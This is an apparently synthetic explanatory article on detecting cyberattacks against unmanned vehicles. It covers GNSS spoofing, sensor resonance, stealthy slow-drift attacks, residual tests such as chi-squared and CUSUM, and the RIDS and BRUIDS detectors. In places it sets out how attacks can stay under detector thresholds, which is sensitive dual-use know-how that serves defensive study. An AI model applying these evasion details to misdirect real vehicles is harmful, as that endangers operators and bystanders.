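# How Unmanned Systems Detect Cyberattacks, Withstand Attackers Who Adapt, and Keep Threats from Accumulating

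## Unmanned systems, attacks on them, and the three questions

An unmanned system is a vehicle without a crew, together with its control station and the links between them. The vehicle may fly, drive, sail or dive. Surveyors, delivery firms and armed forces operate such systems, often far out of sight. A cyberattack on an unmanned system deliberately interferes with its signals, software or data to misdirect the vehicle, disable it or steal information from it.

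A crew would notice if a compass swung the wrong way or a coastline appeared in the wrong place. An unmanned system has no crew on board, so it needs other means of protection, and research on these mainly addresses three questions. Can the system detect an attack on itself? Do its defences work against an attacker who has studied them? Can it keep small errors and hidden compromises from building up until they do serious harm?

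### The parts of a small drone

One example of an unmanned system is a four-rotor drone that inspects power lines. Its inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers in one small unit) measure rotation and acceleration. A satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, usually for GPS, supplies position and velocity. A compass supplies heading, and a barometer supplies height. All of these send their data to the flight controller, a small computer that runs the autopilot. The autopilot is the software that estimates the vehicle's state and drives its motors.

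PX4, an open-source autopilot whose code also runs boats, rovers and submarines, does this work in a fixed order. An estimator combines the sensor readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (how the drone is tilted and which way it points). A controller compares that estimate with where the drone should be and calculates a correction; for a position error, the correction is a new tilt and thrust. A mixer then turns the correction into a command for each motor. Because the controller has access only to the estimated position, an attacker who can change the estimate can move the drone.

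Between GNSS reports, the estimator predicts the drone's motion from the inertial sensors. These predictions are usable for only a few seconds before the errors in velocity and position grow too large, according to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the manual for another open-source autopilot. Each GNSS report corrects the prediction, and many attack detectors monitor the residual, which is the difference between the two. Because these errors grow so quickly, the drone depends heavily on GNSS. Most small drones use GPS as their only navigation source for following waypoints, staying inside permitted areas and returning home, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), and civilian GPS signals are not encrypted.

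A typical PX4 drone also has a telemetry radio, which connects it to the ground control station, the computer people use to plan missions, send commands and read telemetry. Many drones carry a second, more powerful computer for tasks such as collision prevention. This companion computer usually runs Linux. In the layout that PX4's *Companion Computers* describes, traffic to the ground and the cloud usually passes through it, so an intruder there could interfere with communication between the operator and the aircraft. The companion computer can also control the autopilot, according to ArduPilot's *Companion Computers*.

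*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Leavens, 2025) describes the flight software and the support software beneath it, such as Linux, as a large attack surface. Some attacks need no software bug, because the protocol between ground station and drone permits commands that a hostile sender can use to make the drone misbehave. Leavens calls these attacks stealthy, a word with a narrower meaning in research on detectors.

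### Where attacks enter

The broadest account of entry points is Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a review that organizes a field), which the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted for July 2026. It sorts attacks by communication channel (cable, radio, light, sound or satellite) and by phase of the vehicle's life (before, during or after the mission).

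Before the mission, a technician connects the drone to a laptop by USB, inserts a memory card or pairs the drone with a phone to load the route and any new firmware (the software stored in the device itself). People tend to trust these connections, but an attacker who controls the laptop or the card can alter the route or the firmware before take-off.

In flight, the radio links become the main point of attack. The drone exchanges commands and telemetry with its ground station, and it may also communicate with other drones, mobile phone networks and satellites. Attackers can jam these links, eavesdrop on them or send false messages. They can also spoof GNSS by transmitting false navigation signals that the receiver accepts as real. Jamming the best-protected link may push the drone onto a backup that was added for robustness but is easier to attack.

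After landing, the same cables and cards are used to retrieve the drone's data, and malicious software picked up in the field can spread from the drone to the computers that read it. If a drone is captured, whoever has it can extract its keys and copy its firmware. If the owner later recovers the aircraft, it may contain hidden additions.

One known attack makes an inertial sensor resonate so that its readings oscillate wildly. Because the attack uses no communication link, it has no obvious row in a scheme that classifies attacks by channel.

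To build the map, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh searched the Scopus database on 30 October 2025 for papers published from 2015 to 2025. Four queries returned 3,390 records, 2,935 of them unique. Two reviewers sorted these by title and abstract and kept 1,899. Their agreement was close to perfect, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.98. But they read only 16 papers in full to decide whether a paper belonged, and the review's main count of coverage rests on titles alone:

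| Channel | Before the mission | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable or tether | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Radio | 331 | 576 | 1 |
| Light | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Sound | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Satellite | 58 | 178 | 0 |

The table's cells add up to 1,201, so at least about 700 papers have titles that name no such combination. The 331 radio papers in the first column seem odd, given the reviewers' remark that work on the pre-mission phase is often not specific to unmanned vehicles. The table is a fair guide to what researchers choose to write about, but it gives little indication of how good the work is. A separate tally of test settings is better evidence of quality, and ten of its 71 entries are field tests.

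Two gaps in the literature are too large for the search method to explain. Only one title deals with a named channel after the mission, and surface and underwater vehicles get much less attention than aerial ones. Ten titles concern acoustic links and about 900 concern radio, although sound is often the only practical long-range channel under water. The search used abbreviations such as USV and UUV, so it may have missed some maritime papers, such as those with "autonomous ships" in the title, but it is unlikely to have missed hundreds. Most of what researchers know about detection therefore comes from aircraft that can receive GNSS signals, and it is unclear how much of it applies to submerged vehicles, which cannot.

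### Why detection often has to happen on board

Specialists on the ground could handle detection, much as analysts in carmakers' security operations centres already handle incident reports from many vehicles at once. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, doubt that such centres can give autonomous vehicles the near-real-time response they need. The centres depend on a stable connection, which a moving vehicle may lose and an attack may cut. Large fleets also send more data than a centre can easily process, and resolving an incident sometimes takes days or weeks, even when the compromised component is critical.

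Jamming shows the difficulty most plainly, because it blocks the link needed to report the attack to the operator. A small drone that loses its command link will hover, fly home or land without the operator's help, depending on its settings (Sharifi et al.).

Speed also matters. Most of PX4's inertial sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and publish 250 updates a second, so about 60 updates pass before even a quick operator, reacting within a quarter of a second, can respond. That delay hardly matters for a slow fault, but it does for an attack on the inertial sensors, because the drone uses them to stay upright. In *Flight Recovery of MAVs with Compromised IMU* (2018), researchers fed a small drone's inertial unit the kind of oscillation that resonance produces, which requires the vehicle to isolate the sensor immediately. Their software did so and the drone kept hovering, though it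 relied on a position source that was more accurate and updated more often than ordinary GPS.

An attack detector on a drone needs to be fast as well as accurate. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) examines an attack that cuts an inertial sensor's output from 1,600 readings a second to 12.5. A detector recognised the change with over 99 percent accuracy, but it had to wait for the slowed sensor's readings before it could decide. A later alarm lowers the chance that a parachute or other emergency measure will work in time.

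Human operators still have a role. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that when a built-in safety response triggers, the vehicle by default first holds in place for a few seconds so that the operator can notice and override. That is sensible for a lost radio link but less so for a spoofed position, because a drone that holds a false position can drift with it. If GNSS data are already wrong when the drone starts up, PX4 has no earlier estimate to compare them with and cannot detect the problem automatically, so the operator has to notice that the drone is in the wrong place on the map. Hamad and Steinhorst likewise want local detection and response to work alongside the central team, which can see patterns across a fleet that no single vehicle can.

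### Three notions and their neighbours

**Attacks and faults.** *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of drone flights with estimation problems, separates three terms that people often mix up. A fault is a defect in the system, an anomaly is a deviation from expected behaviour, and a failure is the loss of function that may result. An attack differs from all three because someone intends it, chooses when it happens and may respond to what the vehicle does next. A detector observes only the anomaly, not the intent, and a worn bearing or a squall can also produce an anomaly. Even investigators struggle to tell an attack from other causes. After an S-100 drone crashed into its control vehicle in South Korea in 2012 and killed one person, the military reportedly looked into whether North Korean interference with GPS had caused the crash (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned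 Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, 2025).

Whether a problem is a fault or an attack matters because the right response can differ. PX4 uses a single set of checks for GNSS signals that are "malicious or erroneous". Its default setting assumes that GNSS is generally reliable and will recover, so if GNSS disagrees with the estimator's position for a long time, the estimator resets to the GNSS position when it has no other source of position. This works when the receiver has just come out from behind a building, but if an attacker is spoofing the signal, the drone accepts a false position. An attacker can also trigger a fault response on purpose. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) gives the example of a drone that hovers whenever it loses its link. An attacker can jam the link to hold the drone in place, where it is easier to capture or shoot down.

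**Adaptation and poisoning.** An adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Some jammers, for instance, track a radio's frequency-hopping pattern and follow it, even though the radio is working as designed. Poisoning corrupts the defence itself. Many detectors learn from data what normal flight looks like, so an attacker who can corrupt those data can teach the detector something false. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh list poisoned model updates that reach a fleet through the cloud, and false training labels that spread as the drones in a swarm learn from one another.

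Adaptation and poisoning therefore need different remedies, though a patient attacker can use both. Engineers can counter adaptation with a detector that still works when the attacker knows its design. To counter poisoning, they also need to control what the detector learns from, because a detector that has survived every adaptive attack in the laboratory may still fail after one bad update.

Accumulation is the build-up of harm from steps that are each too small or too well hidden to trigger a response. Within a mission, physical error builds up in the drone's position or heading. One good reference, such as a mapped landmark or a fixed radio beacon, can remove this error, and it stops growing anyway when the drone lands.

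An attacker's access builds up across missions and vehicles. A foothold is access that an attacker keeps after the first intrusion, and landing the vehicle does not end it. Shrestha and colleagues recount that a virus got into the US drone control systems at Creech Air Force Base in 2011 and stayed there despite repeated attempts to remove it. Unfixed flaws also accumulate. Hamad and Steinhorst recall that the WannaCry ransomware exploited a flaw for which a patch already existed, and note that many low-end devices cannot install updates over the air. If every drone in a fleet has the same flaw, one discovery puts all of them at risk.

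### Three test cases

A gust of wind pushes the inspection drone two metres off its line. A detector that compares the drone's motion with a still-air model will compute a large residual and may raise an alarm. By the definitions above, this is an anomaly without a fault or an attack, so the alarm is false. The detector's false alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nobody is attacking. *On-board Deep-learning-based Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Fault Cause Detection and Identification* (2020) instead counts abrupt wind changes and bird strikes as "physical attacks", whether or not they are intentional. Its advice that the vehicle should identify the cause holds under either definition, because the wrong reaction can make things worse, as hard braking does after a tyre bursts.

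Comparing sensors can often distinguish a gust from a false GNSS signal. A gust moves the drone, so the accelerometers and the GNSS receiver both register it, while a false signal changes only what the receiver reports. PX4 can also estimate the wind and allow for it. A cruder remedy is to wait for the gust to pass before declaring a fault. For aircraft with a separate forward motor, PX4's developers advise setting the timeout for declaring that motor failed to longer than the gusts of normal flight. A similar delay in an attack detector would reduce false alarms but give an attacker that much time undetected.

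An attacker spoofs a drone's GNSS receiver so that its reported position drifts sideways at three centimetres a second. The controller steers the other way to correct an error that does not exist. After ten minutes the drone is 18 metres off its line, but its own estimate still shows it on course. If the receiver reports five times a second, the false position moves six millimetres between reports, far less than a standard receiver's typical uncertainty of about 0.8 metres.

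Detectors that monitor residuals respond well to abrupt jumps but raise no alarm for a long time under slow drift, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025). PX4 has a GNSS drift limit of 0.1 metres a second, but it applies only while the vehicle is stationary, before the estimator starts to use GPS, so it gives no protection in flight. By default, PX4 also flags two receivers that disagree by more than five metres horizontally, but two receivers that pick up the same false signal can drift together without exceeding that limit. Wang (2024), in *QUADFormer*, describes earlier experiments in which researchers used both overt and covert GPS spoofing to capture a real small drone, the Hornet Mini, which then crashed.

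The nudge is an attack, and the error it causes accumulates within the mission. It is stealthy in the narrow sense if it raises no more alarms than usual in a given detector, though a camera that tracks the power line might expose it at once. An undetectable attack meets a stronger condition: its measurements are identical to those of some normal operation, so no detector that uses them can find it. The nudge is also adaptive if the attacker chose three centimetres a second because the drone's detector reacts at five, but not if the attacker's equipment just happens to drift that slowly.

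A drone follows its route exactly, its residuals stay small and its pictures are sharp, but its firmware contains code that someone added before delivery and that will act on a later date. A detector that monitors the drone's motion would find no anomaly, yet the attack has already succeeded, and the foothold will outlast this mission and the next. Shrestha and colleagues warn that such changes may be difficult to detect once the vehicle is on a mission.

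Altered code in the autopilot could in principle disable even a better detector running beside it, because PX4's middleware runs in a single address space, where all modules use the same memory. The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere the altered code cannot reach. Attestation provides this evidence through a hardware-rooted proof that the device is running the software it should. A maintenance computer can require that proof before it accepts a mission plan or lets the motors start, and again when the drone returns.

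## Detecting an attack from sensors and motion

Most onboard attack detectors use a model to predict each sensor's next reading from the vehicle's last known state and the controller's commands to the motors. They then test whether the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings, is too large to be ordinary noise.

The method relies on physics that an attacker cannot change. In their review of this kind of detection for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has because its state evolves according to fixed physical laws. Someone who spoofs a drone's GNSS receiver can alter the reported position, but the drone still has the same mass and its rotors produce the same thrust.

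Suppose the inspection drone flies along the power line at five metres a second and its GNSS receiver reports five times a second. The model predicts an advance of one metre between reports. If the receiver reports 1.3 metres, the residual is 0.3 metres, well within the usual error of a standard receiver. A residual of six metres would be hard to explain as noise. Most serious attacks produce residuals between these two values, and detectors differ mainly in how they test the residual and how accurate their predictions are.

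### Testing the residual

The chi-squared test examines one set of readings at a time. It raises an alarm at step k if

z(k) = r(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(k) > α

Here r(k) is the list of residuals, Σ is their covariance matrix (how much the residuals normally vary, individually and together), and α is the threshold. With a single sensor, z is the squared residual divided by its variance.

Designers set the threshold α from the false alarm rate they can tolerate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explains that this rate is one divided by the average run length, which is the average number of steps before a false alarm. If the noise follows a normal distribution, z follows a chi-squared distribution, and designers can read α from a standard table. For one sensor that reports five times a second, one false alarm an hour means an average run length of 18,000 steps.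 The threshold is then about 16, so a residual sets off the alarm only if it exceeds four standard deviations, or 3.2 metres if the standard deviation is 0.8 metres.

A windowed test adds up the last n values instead:

W(k) = z(k−n+1) + … + z(k) > τ

Noise tends to average out over the window, but a persistent error does not. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) extends the same tuning by false alarm rate to the windowed test. If a single-reading test and a windowed test each raise a false alarm in one of every hundred blocks of ten readings, an attack that shifts the residual by 1.5 standard deviations sets off the single-reading test in about 31 percent of blocks and the windowed test in about 81 percent. These figures hold if the noise is normal and independent from one reading to the next. However, a long window makes a short attack harder to detect, because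 it combines the attack with unaffected readings.

The cumulative sum, often abbreviated to CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running score:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

At each step, the score rises by the size of the residual, |r|, and falls by a fixed allowance b, but it never drops below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. With b = 1.0 and a threshold of 5, an attack that holds |r| at 1.5 adds 0.5 at every step. Starting from zero, the score reaches 5 at the tenth step and triggers the alarm at the eleventh.

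| Size of residual, held constant | Step at which the alarm sounds | Time at five readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3 | 0.6 s |
| 2.0 | 6 | 1.2 s |
| 1.5 | 11 | 2.2 s |
| 1.1 | 51 | 10.2 s |
| 1.0 | never | never |

In the last row the allowance cancels the residual exactly, so the attack can continue indefinitely, and an attacker who knows b can aim for that. Lowering b would help, but b has to stay above the average size of the residual in normal flight, or noise alone will push the score up to the threshold. The threshold is harder to choose than for the chi-squared test because no exact formula links it to the false alarm rate. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* does refer to approximations that designers can make as accurate as they like.

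### Control invariants and the 91-degree threshold

None of these tests can make up for a poor prediction. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built their model from recorded missions. Vehicles of one type share the same equations of motion, so the researchers took a standard template for quadrotors, six-rotor drones or rovers and used software to fit the unknown coefficients to recorded commands and movements. Engineers call this system identification. The result is a pair of equations:

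x′ = Ax + Bu
y = Cx + Du

In these equations, u is the target, such as a commanded roll angle (sideways tilt), x is the internal state, x′ is the next state, and y is the roll angle the vehicle should actually show. A, B, C and D are the fitted matrices. Choi and colleagues call the equations control invariants because they capture the vehicle's control software as well as its physics. For one drone, the fit settled after about five missions. The researchers then inserted the check into the compiled control program, so they did not need its source code. The check slowed the program by less than 2.3 percent.

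The detector was tested on eleven combinations of vehicle and autopilot software, some real and some simulated. It raised no false alarms in 20 new attack-free missions per combination. In another 20 missions per combination, it caught every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. In more detailed tests on two real vehicles, it detected false inertial readings on a drone after 0.1 seconds and a false GPS position on a rover after 0.6 seconds. Detecting a corrupted control setting on the drone took 1.1 seconds because the setting took time to affect the drone's motion.

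These results come from attacks that the researchers simulated with code inside the vehicle's software, and many were crude. In a test of different attack strengths, even the weakest random attack replaced the roll angle with values up to 36 degrees in either direction, which a detector could catch without being sensitive.

It is not entirely clear how insensitive the detector was. For the IRIS+, a real drone, Choi and colleagues give a roll threshold of 91 degrees over a window of 2.6 seconds, and *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020) repeats the rule in that form. Read literally, this would let a drone tip onto its side without an alarm. But the published algorithm compares the threshold with the mean squared error since the window opened. On this reading, 91 is in squared degrees,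 equivalent to a steady error of about 9.5 degrees.

That limit still allows large errors. A hovering drone whose roll estimate is wrong by 9.5 degrees accelerates sideways at about 1.6 metres per second squared, which would carry it more than five metres in one window if nothing corrected it. An error that starts halfway through the window must reach about 13.5 degrees to raise the alarm before the detector resets.

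The threshold is loose because Choi and colleagues set it to the largest error that occurred in normal training missions, and their model makes sizeable errors. The model is linear, replaces the autopilot's real control algorithm with a simpler standard one, and leaves out wind. It overshoots on sharp turns. Within each window, it works from its own earlier predictions rather than sensor readings, so its errors can compound until the window ends and it restarts from the vehicle's reported state. Dash and colleagues found that the gap between prediction and measurement widens further when a drone changes mode, for example from level flight to landing, which pushes the threshold higher still. But some vehicles' thresholds are looser than others. For a real 3DR Solo drone, the same procedure gave a threshold of 13.5 over half a second, equivalent to a steady error of about 3.7 degrees.

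### Kalman-filter residuals

A Kalman filter corrects its prediction at every step. It computes

new estimate = prediction + K × residual

where the gain K depends on how much noise the designer expects from the sensors and from the model. The extended Kalman filter does the same for vehicles whose equations of motion are not linear. The estimator in many autopilots is already a filter of this kind, so the residual is available at almost no extra cost.

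Frequent correction keeps the residual small in normal flight, which allows a tighter threshold. But it also lets a false sensor reading pull the estimate towards itself, which helps keep the residual small under a slow drift. Choi's free-running model avoids this weakness within its window.

In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) combined an extended Kalman filter with the cumulative sum. Their drone model has twelve equations, for position, speed, angles and rates of rotation, and keeps the nonlinear terms. For example, the sideways push on a tilted drone depends on the sine of the tilt, which a straight line approximates well only at small angles. On a drone, their detector caught nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2 percent. They also built a linear model with a three-second window to represent Choi's approach, and when it caught nearly all attacks, its false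 alarm rate was around 40 percent.

The comparison is good evidence that a more accurate physical model and the cumulative sum improve detection, but it does not reproduce Choi's setup exactly. The linear version used a Kalman filter, which Choi's detector does not, and Choi's window lengths were specific to each vehicle. The window mattered because it reset the score at fixed intervals, so a weak attack could keep the score just below the threshold in each window. The attacks also differed. In the timing tests, Quinonez and colleagues added small constant errors to a gyroscope's readings. These errors are much harder to detect than random roll angles.

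Weather is more likely to cause false alarms in a sensitive detector. Quinonez and colleagues say a drone's controller can usually compensate for wind below about five metres a second, but their model did not include wind, and strong gusts set off false alarms in a simulation. The false alarms stopped when the researchers added a wind sensor and put its readings into the model. They could not confirm this on the real drone because there was little wind on the days they flew. In Choi's wind test, the error stayed small up to 25 metres a second, which is storm force. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they fit the general pattern that a threshold loose enough to prevent false alarms in a storm will also let a good deal of interference go undetected. *Securing Platooning Vehicles* reports that small, persistent attacks on individual sensors can get past even the tighter detector.

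### Working out which sensor is wrong

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the faulty sensor. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), Guo, Kim and colleagues built a detector to do this, called RIDS (robot intrusion detection system), and tested it on a small two-wheeled Khepera robot. The robot had a wheel encoder, which measured how far each wheel had turned; a lidar, which measured distances to the walls with a laser; and an indoor positioning system, which took the place of GPS. Each could supply the robot's position and heading, given its previous position or a map.

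One obvious approach is a majority vote, but it fails if an attacker corrupts two of the three sensors and makes them agree. RIDS instead runs several hypotheses at once, each of which takes a particular sensor or group of sensors as the reference and treats the rest as suspect. Under each hypothesis it goes through the same calculation:

1. It compares the reference sensor with the planned motion to estimate whether the wheels did something other than what the controller commanded.
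2. It predicts the robot's new position again, with that difference included.
3. It refines the prediction with the reference sensor.
4. It compares the suspect sensors with the result.

A hypothesis that relies on a corrupted sensor usually fits the robot's physics badly. RIDS selects the hypothesis with the best fit and applies chi-squared tests to the errors it implies. Because a bump in the floor can produce one bad reading, RIDS reports a sensor attack only after two positive tests in a row, and a wheel attack only after three positive tests out of six.

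Guo and colleagues ran 20 experiments in which the robot drove around obstacles in a three-by-four-metre space. Eleven included attacks: code that altered sensor readings or wheel commands, false positioning signals, a blocked lidar, a disconnected cable and a jammed wheel. RIDS detected the attacks in all eleven and correctly identified the affected sensors, even in runs where only one of the three sensors was unaffected. Detection took an average of 0.35 seconds for attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds for attacks on the wheels, mostly because RIDS waits for repeated positives. False positive and false negative rates were both just under 1 percent. These rates were calculated over moments within a run, and many of the errors came just after an attack started or stopped.

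These delays seem more worrying at higher speeds. The Khepera moved at about five centimetres a second, so it travelled less than two centimetres before a typical sensor alarm. A drone at ten metres a second would travel 3.5 metres in the same time. But Guo and colleagues expect delays to be shorter on faster vehicles, which run their control cycles more often.

RIDS can miss an attack that stays below its thresholds, but Guo and colleagues argue that such an attack does little harm. To avoid an alarm, the attacker had to keep the false shift in position under two centimetres and the change in wheel speed under 0.006 metres a second. They add that the controller prevents the effects from accumulating.

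This is convincing for their robot. Two centimetres matters little in that room, and although the permitted change in wheel speed is about an eighth of the robot's normal speed, the controller can correct the path as long as it has a sound position. The robot had two independent fixed references, the positioning system and the lidar with its map of the walls, so a false position could not drift far without contradicting one of them. RIDS requires the reference sensors in each hypothesis to determine the vehicle's whole state, so a compass alone is not enough because it supplies only heading. A drone over open country may have a single GNSS receiver and no other source of position, in which case every hypothesis that yields a lasting position has to rely on that receiver.

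### Checking satellite navigation on one vehicle

Some checks therefore examine the GNSS signal itself. A receiver measures its distance to several satellites from the signals' travel times and uses those distances to calculate its position. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* describes GPS spoofing in two steps. Strong false signals first draw the receiver away from the real satellites, and the attacker then alters the apparent distances or the satellite data. Both steps can leave traces.

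**Signal strength.** Genuine GNSS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and their strength is fairly predictable. A sudden rise in total power, or in the strength of many satellites' signals at once, suggests a nearby transmitter. Most receivers already measure signal strength, so this check is easy to add. But the readings also change whenever a drone banks or passes behind a building, and an attacker who matches the power of the real signals may cause no obvious rise.

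**Code-carrier divergence.** A receiver can track changes in distance both from the timing of the code in the signal and from the phase of the radio wave that carries the code. For a genuine signal, the two measurements should change almost in step. If a spoofer delays the code to create a false distance but does not adjust the carrier to match, they diverge. The upper atmosphere and reflections from buildings also make them differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance. It fails against a spoofer that keeps the code and carrier consistent.

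Signal direction can also help reveal spoofing, because real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its false signals from one place. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that used a rapidly moving receiving antenna. The movement affects signals from different directions differently, but affects all signals from a single transmitter in the same way. These differences are harder for a spoofer to imitate, but detecting them requires extra hardware, and small drones have little weight or power to spare.

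**Agreement with inertial sensors.** If a drone in steady flight appears to be one metre off its predicted position after 0.2 seconds, a real movement would have required an acceleration of about 50 metres per second squared, five times that of gravity. If the accelerometers recorded nothing unusual, the reported position is almost certainly wrong. Inertial sensors are less useful for this check over longer periods. An uncorrected accelerometer error of just 0.05 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute, so a slow false drift could go undetected.

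**Agreement with cameras.** A drone can estimate its speed from its height and the movement of the ground in images from a downward-facing camera. The detector compares this speed with the GNSS velocity. Recognising a mapped landmark works even better, because it gives a position that does not drift. Cameras work poorly in darkness and over water or fresh snow, and attackers can target them too. Choi and colleagues cite an attack that altered the visible ground beneath a drone to mislead its optical-flow sensor.

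Tests of these ideas fall into two groups that hardly overlap. Vehicle tests usually skip the radio stage. When Quinonez and colleagues fed a drone false GPS positions, their detector raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds because the reported motion did not match the commands to the rotors. They produced the false positions in software, as Choi and colleagues did for the rover, so these experiments show how well a motion model detects a wrong position but not whether a receiver could have recognised the false radio signal.

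Tests of signal checks rely heavily on two sets of recordings. TEXBAT, the Texas Spoofing Test Battery from the University of Texas at Austin, contains digitised GPS signals recorded from a stationary antenna and a moving vehicle under several spoofing attacks. Some attacks shift the receiver's clock and others its position, and the false signals range from much stronger than the real ones to nearly equal in power. OAKBAT, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is similar but also includes signals from Galileo, the European system. Researchers can play the same attack through different receivers, which makes their results comparable, and they don't need to transmit anything.

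The TEXBAT and OAKBAT recordings contain only a handful of attacks, and neither set includes the matching motor commands, inertial readings and camera images from a drone in flight. Researchers can use them to test checks of signal strength and code-carrier divergence, but not whether a whole vehicle would detect a conflict between the spoofed signal and its other data. If researchers train and test a learned detector on different parts of the same recording, it may score well by learning features of that transmitter, antenna or location. Training on TEXBAT and testing on OAKBAT is a stricter test, though the two sets share much of their design. As of 2026, Sharifi and colleagues still list combined GNSS and inertial spoofing detection for low-cost autopilots as a direction for future research.

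### Attack or fault

The equations behind RIDS represent a sensor attack as an extra quantity added to the reading, and a loose connector can add the same quantity. Two of the attacks in the experiments, the disconnected cable and the jammed wheel, would be ordinary faults if they happened by accident. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that RIDS does not distinguish attacks from faults. The model can also be wrong, for example when a drone picks up a heavy package and no longer responds as it did in training.

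Attacks are also rare, so most alarms have other causes even if the detector is good. If a fleet is attacked once every 10,000 flight hours, and faults, gusts or modelling errors set off an alarm once every 100 hours, then even a detector that catches every attack will raise about 99 percent of its alarms for other reasons.

Designers can prevent some of these alarms by adding a wind sensor. They can also build a separate model for each payload, as Choi and colleagues suggest, so that the detector does not compare a loaded drone with an empty one.

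Comparing sensors also helps distinguish attacks from faults. A worn gyroscope usually fails alone, so a second gyroscope of a different design should still give accurate readings. If the readings from two gyroscopes of the same model start to oscillate together, vibration or a resonance attack is more likely than two simultaneous breakdowns. With GNSS, reflections from a building tend to affect some satellites more than others, which makes the measured distances inconsistent with one another. A competent spoofer produces consistent distances that give the wrong position. If that position also contradicts the inertial sensors and the camera, an accidental fault is unlikely.

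A vehicle can also test whether a signal comes from outside. Guo and colleagues cite a method that adds random probes to sensors that emit their own signal. For instance, a lidar could skip a pulse at an unpredictable moment. If it still receives an echo, the light came from another source. That result rules out a dead sensor as the explanation, but the source may be another robot with a similar lidar rather than an attacker.

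Other evidence takes longer to collect. An error that grows from flight to flight, or rises with motor temperature, points to wear. If several vehicles lose their position in the same place, the cause is probably local interference.

Proof that a signal is false does not prove that someone meant to attack the vehicle receiving it. Quinonez and colleagues mention reports that GPS spoofing affected more than 24 vessels in the Black Sea, and that experts believe the signals were a defence against drones. If so, the spoofing was deliberate but not aimed at the ships. Their receivers were still wrong, and a crewless boat in those waters would have had to stop relying on GNSS before anyone could work out the intended target.

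## Detecting compromised software, messages and mission files

Sensor checks cannot find the hidden code in the inspection drone's firmware, because the drone flies normally until the date the code acts. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) cites a real case in which a contractor put a "time bomb" into the firmware of drone goggles, which made them fail at a predefined time. To find such an intrusion before it affects a flight, a defender has to examine what the intruder changed, which may be the software, the messages between the drone's computers or the files that define the mission.

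### Four ways to recognise an intrusion

Software that looks for such changes is called an intrusion detection system. The survey *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) describes four types.

Signature-based detection compares files or traffic with patterns from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes from malware. It raises few false alarms but misses uncatalogued attacks. Anomaly-based detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks, but it may also flag a legitimate command that operators rarely use. In specification-based detection, engineers write rules for what the vehicle may do, and the detector checks whether the vehicle follows them. This needs no examples of attacks, but it covers only the behaviour that the engineers thought of. Hybrid systems combine these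 methods. One in the survey uses written rules to flag an attack and a learned model to confirm it.

Suppose an intruder in the inspection drone's companion computer commands the autopilot to land halfway along the power line. A signature-based detector will flag the command only if it resembles one from a known attack. An anomaly-based detector will probably flag it if no training flight included a landing there. A written rule that allows landings only at listed sites, except in an emergency, will catch the command even if it is correctly formatted.

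### Behaviour rules and patient attackers

The best-known set of written rules for drones is BRUIDS (Behavior Rule-based Unmanned Air Vehicle Intrusion Detection System). Mitchell and Chen (2014), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection of Malicious Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Behavior Rule Specifications*, designed it for military aircraft. It has seven rules:

- keep weapons safe outside the battlespace
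- report accurate data
- give true reports about other drones
- keep the landing gear up except at the home air base
- send data only to approved destinations
- leave countermeasures such as flares off when there is no threat
- use minimum thrust while loitering

Each rule addresses a particular threat. The landing-gear rule, for example, is meant to catch an attacker who tries to capture the drone by landing it somewhere else. A neighbouring drone or a ground station checks the drone against these rules and tests the accuracy of the drone's data against its own sensor readings.

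Mitchell and Chen turned the rules into a list of possible states, each a combination of position, flight phase, thrust, landing gear and so on. The full ranges of these variables gave about 10²⁸ combinations. Merging values that the rules treat alike, such as all positions inside the battlespace, cut the list to 4,608 states, of which 165 are safe. The monitor then calculates a compliance score:

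c = time in safe states / total time observed

It raises an alarm if c falls below a threshold. Noise and lost packets cause the monitor to misread some states (1 percent in the main example).

The study models three types of attacker. A reckless attacker breaks the rules at every opportunity. A random attacker breaks them only some of the time, to avoid detection. An opportunistic attacker breaks them more often when the monitor makes more errors, because the errors help hide the attack. The table below shows the results for reckless and random attackers with a threshold of 0.9. The middle column is the average score that follows from the 1 percent error rate.

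| Share of time spent attacking | Average compliance score | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (reckless) | 0.01 | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.005% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 8.0% |
| 20% | 0.79 | 23.3% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 35.5% |
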